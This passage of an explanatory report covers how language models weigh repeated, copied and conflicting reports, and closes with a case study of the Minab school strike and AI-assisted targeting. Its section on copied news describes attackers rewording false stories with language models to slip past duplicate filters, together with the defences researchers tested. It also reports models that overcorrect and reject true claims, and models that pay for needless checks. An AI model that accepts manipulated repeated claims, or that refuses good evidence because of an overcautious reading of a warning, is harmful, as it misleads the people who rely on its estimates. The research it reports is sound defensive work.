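An obvious remedy for repetition is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. As in their comparison of simple rules, each case had two sources with three yes/no reports each. The prompt stated the prior, the error rates and the correlation between one source's reports, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability each model should give.

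If the claim starts with a probability of 0.50 and one source reports it three times, the probability should rise to 0.86 when the reports are independent. It should rise to 0.74 when the correlation between reports is 0.3, to 0.69 when it is 0.6, and to 0.65 when the second and third reports are certain to repeat the first. The table also expresses each of these probabilities as an equivalent number of independent reports. Error is the average squared difference from the exact probability.

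| Correlation within a source | Correct worth of three agreeing reports | Worth in Haiku's answers | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with it | Opus's and Sol's error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | 0.0441 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | 0.0230 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | 0.0123 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | 0 |

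Without the instruction to use only each source's earliest report, Opus and Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in almost all of the 2,976 cases. With it, they followed the instruction and so discarded useful evidence unless the later reports were pure copies. Haiku overcounted at every level of correlation. The instruction made its answers worse when the reports were independent or weakly correlated, but better when they were strongly correlated.

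Luna had the opposite problem. It most often answered with the prior, as if it had received no reports. When reports were independent, it gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases, but its error still fell from 0.079 to 0.065 because the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior. Ranking the models by how faithfully they followed the instruction would put Opus and Sol first and Luna last, even though Luna benefited most and Opus and Sol least.

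A gentler note explained that copies add nothing and that the value of other reports from one source depends on how they arose. It was safer than the strict rule, never raising any model's error by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less when the reports were copies.

Real prompts rarely state the correlation. In a smaller follow-up, the prompts omitted the exact rates and described the dependence only in words. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both when the prompts included the rates. Some loss was unavoidable because the prompts no longer contained everything needed for the exact answer. Small changes in format also affected accuracy. Telling Haiku not to show its reasoning reduced its nearly exact answers from 375 to 75 out of 998.

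Shao and colleagues recommend testing each model with the actual prompt it will receive. The convoy could take the reports from past mornings when its drivers learned the truth, run them through the model with and without the instruction, and keep whichever version of the prompt has the better Brier score. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changed.

### Copied news stories

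News articles are a common input for language models, and many are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample omitted most of the archive it came from and the software missed reworded copies. In a labelled sample of 150 matches, 123 were real cases of dependence, mostly stories from news agencies or articles shared between papers with the same owner.

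The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence besides the reports. The table gives the share of 80 such claims that each model accepted as true.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
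| Three copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that correctly counted copies of a report as one source would accept about as many claims after three copies as after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more after three copies. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of claims after one report but only 4% after three copies, so forcing a yes-or-no answer doesn't explain the increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different weakness, accepting nearly every claim after a single unverified report.

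Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when a note identified the copies as one source. It had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report without a note, but it accepted none after copies with the note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people under the same note. In effect, the model treated the note as a warning rather than a count of sources. If the convoy labelled forwarded messages this way, such a model might disregard reports of a real blockage.

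These results only partly agree with the other studies of repetition. Llama 3.2 gave no extra weight to copies from a single outlet, whereas all 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment favoured a claim that one account had repeated. Kawada and Kellis found that models largely discounted an identical second message from a tool. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In arithmetic, a model already has some information about the answer, but when invented facts conflict, it has only the prompt to use.

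Because notes were so unreliable, Metales and colleagues removed copies before the model saw them. They simulated a system that learns from a stream of news, with a language model deciding which claims to accept. Showing the model only the earliest report from each group of copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

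An attacker can get around text matching by rewording the copies. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the text-matching software found none of the rewrites. The researchers added a second test, which measures how many of an article's names, numbers and other details are absent from an earlier article. Independent reporting usually adds such details, while a simple rewrite doesn't. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of articles by journalists who had worked from the same source, because journalists tend to add details of their own.

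Using both tests together on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims reduced the share of lies that phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. Removing copies can't help when two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately. In the simulation, phi4 accepted 60% of such lies with or without the filter.

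### Explicit weights in retrieval systems

A retrieval system can also weight documents before the model reads them. The simplest method is to assign a prior to each type of source, for example a likelihood ratio of 8 for partner agencies and 3 for members of the public. This replaces the model's internal ranking of sources with one the designer can inspect and correct, and it works for sources with no track record. But it treats all sources of one type alike, and it depends on the labels being true.

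If there is a 10% chance that a message labelled as camera output comes from someone who always writes "blocked", the likelihood ratio of "blocked" falls from 18 to 6.3. A program that trusts the label would still use 18. The experiments on source labels also assume that labels are accurate, since weak sources appeared under obviously weak names, such as a random social media handle, whereas an attacker would choose a more credible name. It is mildly reassuring that famous names didn't raise acceptance in the tests by Metales and colleagues. phi4 accepted identical copies attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News less often than copies attributed to invented outlets (0.55 against 0.90).

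The other remedies have given modest or uneven gains. Learned source weights helped mainly when many document collections were adversarial. EVIDENTIALRAG, a Dempster–Shafer system, improved partly by declining to answer more questions. Trustworthiness scores from a language model barely improved results.

A more cautious design would use the model only to extract the claim, source and time from each message. A conventional program would then remove duplicates and apply the likelihood ratios. This would keep repetition and order from affecting the combined estimate, although the model could still misread a message. Opus and Sol can do the calculation themselves when the prompt states all the rates, but if the convoy knows the rates, a few lines of code can do it with less computation.

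### Learning whom to trust and acting on it

Weighting sources by their records would be better than weighting them by type. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can derive such weights from the prompt. Two small models were given a record of five earlier questions with answers from two other AI agents, one always right and the other always wrong. Each model then saw both agents' answers to a new question and had to answer it. Training rewarded correct final answers. When the agents also showed their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems rose from 57% to 86%.

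The models had made little use of the record, although that result looks like learned trust. In a second test, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the agent with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, yet Qwen's accuracy fell only to 81%. When both agents were wrong, it fell to 49%. Qwen seems to have assessed the answers themselves and to have followed the agents too readily.

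The researchers then split the task in two:

1. **Assess the record:** The model sees only the earlier rounds, writes a short profile of each agent and names the most reliable one.
2. **Answer the question:** The model sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the original record.

With a separate reward for naming the right agent, Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems reached 100%, but a model could achieve that score by copying the agent that was always right.

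Harder tests with four agents gave mixed results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two-step method raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 90% to 100% when three of the four agents gave deliberately wrong answers and the model saw only the agents' answers. When all the agents were trying to be right, the method lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 92.5% to 85%. The test had only 40 questions, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

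Using the record also creates a weakness. When the researchers swapped the roles after applying the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. A source that behaves well for five rounds and then lies would do more damage to such a system than to one that ignores the record.

A model may read a record correctly and still act on it badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations with three decisions each, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work or pay for a backup. The prompts stated the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the cheapest action for every decision. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it for all three decisions in 97% of the collaborations, while the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

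The weaker models usually responded to the record, but often too strongly. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based one after it failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but the contracts they chose were too expensive in both cases.

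Most models also bought checks that weren't worth the price. Among 32 scenarios where checking was a mistake, Sonnet paid for a check in 29 and Gemini in 26. One check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary checks across all models, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee.

Yet some of the same models passed up cheaper evidence that they could have gained through ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, relying on one adviser cost slightly more at first than reserving both advisers' routes, but it revealed whether that adviser's route worked and lowered the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet made the better long-term choice once, Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and GPT-5.6 Sol did every time.

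To test whether poor estimates caused the mistakes, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios. Haiku corrected six of its eight earlier errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. A perfect combined estimate did little to improve these models' decisions.

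## From a fused estimate to a decision to act

The convoy can't choose a route from a probability alone. It also needs to know what each mistake would cost. Suppose a needless detour wastes 2 hours, and driving to a blocked bridge costs 8 hours more than taking the detour at the start would have. If *p* is the probability of a blockage, then

expected cost of the detour = 2 × (1 − *p*)

expected cost of driving on = 8 × *p*

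The two are equal when *p* is 0.20. This is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. In general,

action threshold = cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

One public report raises the probability of a blockage to 0.25. The bridge is probably open, but the convoy should take the detour because its expected delay is 1.5 hours, compared with 2 hours for driving on.

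Both delays are measured against the best choice for that day. If 8 hours were instead the total delay at a blocked bridge, an early detour would save only 6 hours. The threshold would then be 2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 0.25, and after one public report the two routes would have the same expected delay.

Near the threshold, small errors in a source's weight can change the decision. If one in five public reporters wants the convoy to turn back, the probability after one report is 0.17 instead of 0.25, and the convoy should drive on.

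### What a check is worth

After one public report, the convoy expects to lose 1.5 hours by taking the detour. A scout who could always find out at once whether the bridge was blocked would remove that loss, because the convoy would take the detour only when it was. Such a scout is therefore worth up to 1.5 hours of the convoy's time.

| Evidence so far | Probability of a blockage | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
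|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Drive on | 48 minutes |
| One public report | 0.25 | Detour | 90 minutes |
| Camera alone | 0.67 | Detour | 40 minutes |
| Public, partner agency and camera | 0.98 | Detour | 2 minutes |

The value peaks at 96 minutes, at the threshold, where the convoy has the most trouble choosing. It is small when the evidence is already strong in either direction.

An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one. If the convoy has one public report and then consults the camera, it should take the detour after "blocked" and drive on after "open". Its expected loss falls from 1.5 hours to 0.28, so the camera is worth about 1.2 hours. A second independent public report is worth only 0.4 hours. A check has value only if one of its possible results would change the decision, so once all three sources have reported "blocked", another public report is worth nothing. Even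 an "open" would leave the probability of a blockage at 0.96.

A perfect check that delays the convoy by half an hour is worth making when the probability is between 0.06 and 0.75. Below that range the convoy should drive on, and above it the convoy should take the detour at once. With no reports, the probability is 0.10, which already justifies sending the scout.

### Harm that can't be undone

Suppose engineers find an apparently abandoned truck on the bridge and consider blowing it up. Doing so would kill anyone inside, but waiting for a crane would take a day. There is no agreed way to weigh a life against a day's delay, but if the engineers treat the death as 999 times as bad as the delay, they should blow up the truck only when the probability that it is empty exceeds 0.999. A ratio of a million would raise the threshold to 0.999999.

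More reports of the same kind usually can't raise the probability to such a threshold. Suppose nine in ten abandoned trucks are empty, so the odds start at 9 to 1. The engineers need odds of 999 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 111. If there is a 5% chance that a shared fault would make every camera show an empty cab whether or not it was empty, the cameras' combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, for the same reason that a possible campaign limits what public reports can prove. Adding cameras therefore can't raise the probability above about 0.994.

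A second kind of evidence, such as a soldier who opens the door, has different faults. If it also has a 5% chance of failing in this way, and the two failures are unrelated, the limits multiply to 400 and the probability can reach 0.9997. This is the mathematical reason to require independent kinds of evidence before an irreversible act. It doesn't apply if the soldier only looks at the camera feed, because the two failures are then related.

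### How records age

If a site has a 5% chance of changing each year, a record of it is still right after *t* years with probability 0.95ᵗ. For a ten-year-old record, this is 0.60.

The same formula gives an expiry date for each kind of action:

| Required probability that the record still holds | Maximum age of the record |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 years |
| 0.95 | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 10 weeks |
| 0.999 | 1 week |

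These figures assume that the entry was right to begin with and that no newer evidence supports it. The 5% rate is only an illustration. The true rate depends on the kind of site, so a single expiry date for a whole database would be too early for some entries and too late for others.

Reviewing a record brings it up to date only if the reviewer looks at newer evidence. Someone who rereads the old entry and finds it in order has learned nothing new about the site, so the review has a likelihood ratio of 1. A database that displays the date of the last review instead of the last observation can make an outdated entry look current.

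### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, according to the Associated Press investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The US government has not accepted responsibility. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that President Trump has said "I don't think it was us", while Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

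Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to a few news organisations, mainly AP, CNN and Bloomberg. Many other articles retell those reports. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and an article from Common Dreams both summarise a CNN report of 7 July, so they don't confirm it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits the Los Angeles Times but says the Defense Intelligence Agency was answering Bloomberg, which suggests that Bloomberg did the original reporting. Even AP, CNN and Bloomberg may have spoken to some of the same officials.

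The school building was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to CNN. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg a playground and sports markings were visible years before the strike. The main US target database, MIDB, still listed the site as a Guard facility. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

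The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database. AP's official said one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but the finding did not spread far enough between agencies. The people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

Some invented numbers show how much that note could have mattered. If 5% of military sites change use each year, a site listed as military ten years ago has a 0.60 probability of still being military without the note. If an analyst is 20 times as likely to report a school where there is one as where there isn't, the note lowers that probability to 0.07.

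The age of the images may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it should already have shown the fence. Reviewers also examined the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine, 2026).

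CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure. The software for developing targets contained alerts that the intelligence was old and needed rechecking. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the sources thought this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, the system had discounted the record for its age, though only through a written alert, and the commanders overrode it.

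Other safeguards were weak too. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date and that cuts to the centre stopped work on updating it. The teams that helped with such checks were cut by 90%, according to an NPR report from Michigan Public (2026). An optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it here.

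### How far AI was involved

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ:

- **People were at fault:** Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would also have looked at it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In this account, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list.
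- **Reliance on AI contributed:** Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that its findings included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Chennamkulath. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site.
- **A chatbot was not decisive:** heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a language model such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the target, contrary to early reports.

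These accounts are partly compatible. Maven could have recommended a site that people had entered years earlier, and people could then have approved the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion and doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the recommendation.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a program could have compared old and new images or found the school on the web. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The argument is fair if the system is designed to look for contrary evidence. A system that takes "Guard facility" from the database and ranks targets by importance would repeat the error faster. Its recommendation would add no evidence beyond the database entry, though an officer who saw both might still have counted them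 as two sources.

### The number of deaths

Published death tolls range from 157 to 182. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimates the total at 157 to 168. Iranian authorities gave 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The authorities' breakdown is inconsistent because it counts "at least 110" schoolchildren but lists 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

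KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a copy of a CNN report, gives the figure of 182. CNN attributes the count, 168 children and 14 adults, to Iranian state media. This figure probably comes from mistaking the total for the number of children, since Amnesty International gives 168 as the total and Airwars has named 34 adults among the dead. Airwars' count is the best supported because researchers can check it name by name.

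### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened the procedure for refreshing targets before a strike. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. Maven also can't correct the main database, so the next person who uses a wrong entry may have to find the error again.

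Better flags would help more with the analyst's lost note than with the bypassed alerts because, if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and went ahead. Warnings may also become less effective when most targets on a list have one, since they no longer help tell targets apart.

The military may have learned less from the strike than it could have. Analysts normally assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reports that they finished the first two within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, which examines all the relevant intelligence. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official disputed part of this account, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

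### What the law requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats both duties as customary law, which binds all states. It also argues that militaries should not make such decisions based on AI output alone.

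"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The law therefore sets no probability that a commander must reach, and an honest mistake after proper checks isn't automatically a violation. But under Article 52 of the Protocol, a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. Elise Baker, a lawyer at the Atlantic Council, told the Daily Herald that being close to a base doesn't change this. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Oral statement at HRC urgent debate on protection of children* adds that failing to take precautions is itself prohibited.

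In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Lotz reports that the mission said the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable", according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

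Whether a check was feasible depends partly on the effort it takes. Getting a new satellite image or searching the web takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or one long working day for about 60 people. Time pressure is a better excuse for not checking a missile launcher that may drive away than a building that has been on a list for years. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

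### Whether people use displayed confidence well

A system can show users its confidence in the hope that they will follow good advice and question bad advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. When they saw the model's confidence, they followed its predictions more often where confidence was high. Their trust became better calibrated, but this alone did not make their decisions more accurate, probably because they could correct the model only where they had information it lacked.

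The way an AI system words its doubt can also affect whether people accept its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, participants agreed with them less and were right more often, although some still accepted wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

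*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the model's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them least.

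None of these experiments showed people grades for the sources behind the advice. The closest evidence is Samet's study of army captains, who disagreed widely about what the grades meant, so putting a letter grade beside each report would probably lead different officers to different decisions. The experiments also used low-stakes tasks, with no pressure from a commander to answer. They support showing calibrated probabilities and asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the machine's, but they don't justify relying on either measure to stop a bad decision under pressure.

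### Rules for acting on a fused estimate

Designers can instead build limits into the procedure. One option is to set the minimum evidence separately for each type of action. For the convoy, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Cost if needless | Cost of failing to act | Threshold | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 0.20 | One public report |
| Tell all agencies to avoid the road for a week | 40 hours | 10 hours | 0.80 | Partner agency and camera agree (0.94) |
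| Blow up the truck | A death | A day's delay | 0.999 or higher | Two unrelated kinds of evidence, including someone who looks inside that day |

Such a table is easy to audit, and it stops a low standard for one decision from spreading to another. Its weakness is that sources it treats as "unrelated" may share an origin. At Minab, a rule that required two sources might have accepted the database entry and a Maven recommendation based on that entry. The rule therefore has to count origins, which requires a record of where each source's information came from.

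Expiry dates deal with old entries directly. An expired entry should block an irreversible action until someone looks at the site again, since CNN's sources suggest that commanders can ignore an alert that only warns. Staff would need to refresh only the entries they are about to act on, not the whole database every week, which would be impossible. A commander may have to override the block in an emergency. The system could then require a name and a reason, which would at least make "expediency" visible to whoever reviews the decision.

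Visible dissent means keeping an objection attached to the estimate instead of averaging it away. When the public and the partner agency report "blocked" and the camera outputs "open", the fused probability is 0.22, close to the 0.25 from a single public report. But that combination should occur on only about one day in fifty, so it may also mean that one of the sources has failed. An officer who sees only 0.22 would not know to check for this. In the Minab case, visible dissent would have required showing the 2019 note beside the target entry and making someone responsible for answering it. Kaine's letter asks what formal procedures exist for analysts to report such concerns and for reviewing a target once they have. If objections can halt an action, anyone who can file one has the power to stop it. It would be reasonable to give that power to identified analysts, but not to anonymous members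 of the public, who could stop every convoy.

A system can abstain, giving no recommendation, when the evidence is too weak or contradictory. With a half-hour check available, the convoy's program could abstain when its estimate falls between 0.06 and 0.75 and ask for a scout. The designer must still decide what happens in the meantime, because doing nothing also has consequences. Holding back a strike on a building is usually the safer default, but holding back an earthquake alert leaves people without a warning. Abstention also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. A program with only the old entry for Minab, no discount for the entry's age, and no access to the analyst's note would have had little reason to abstain.
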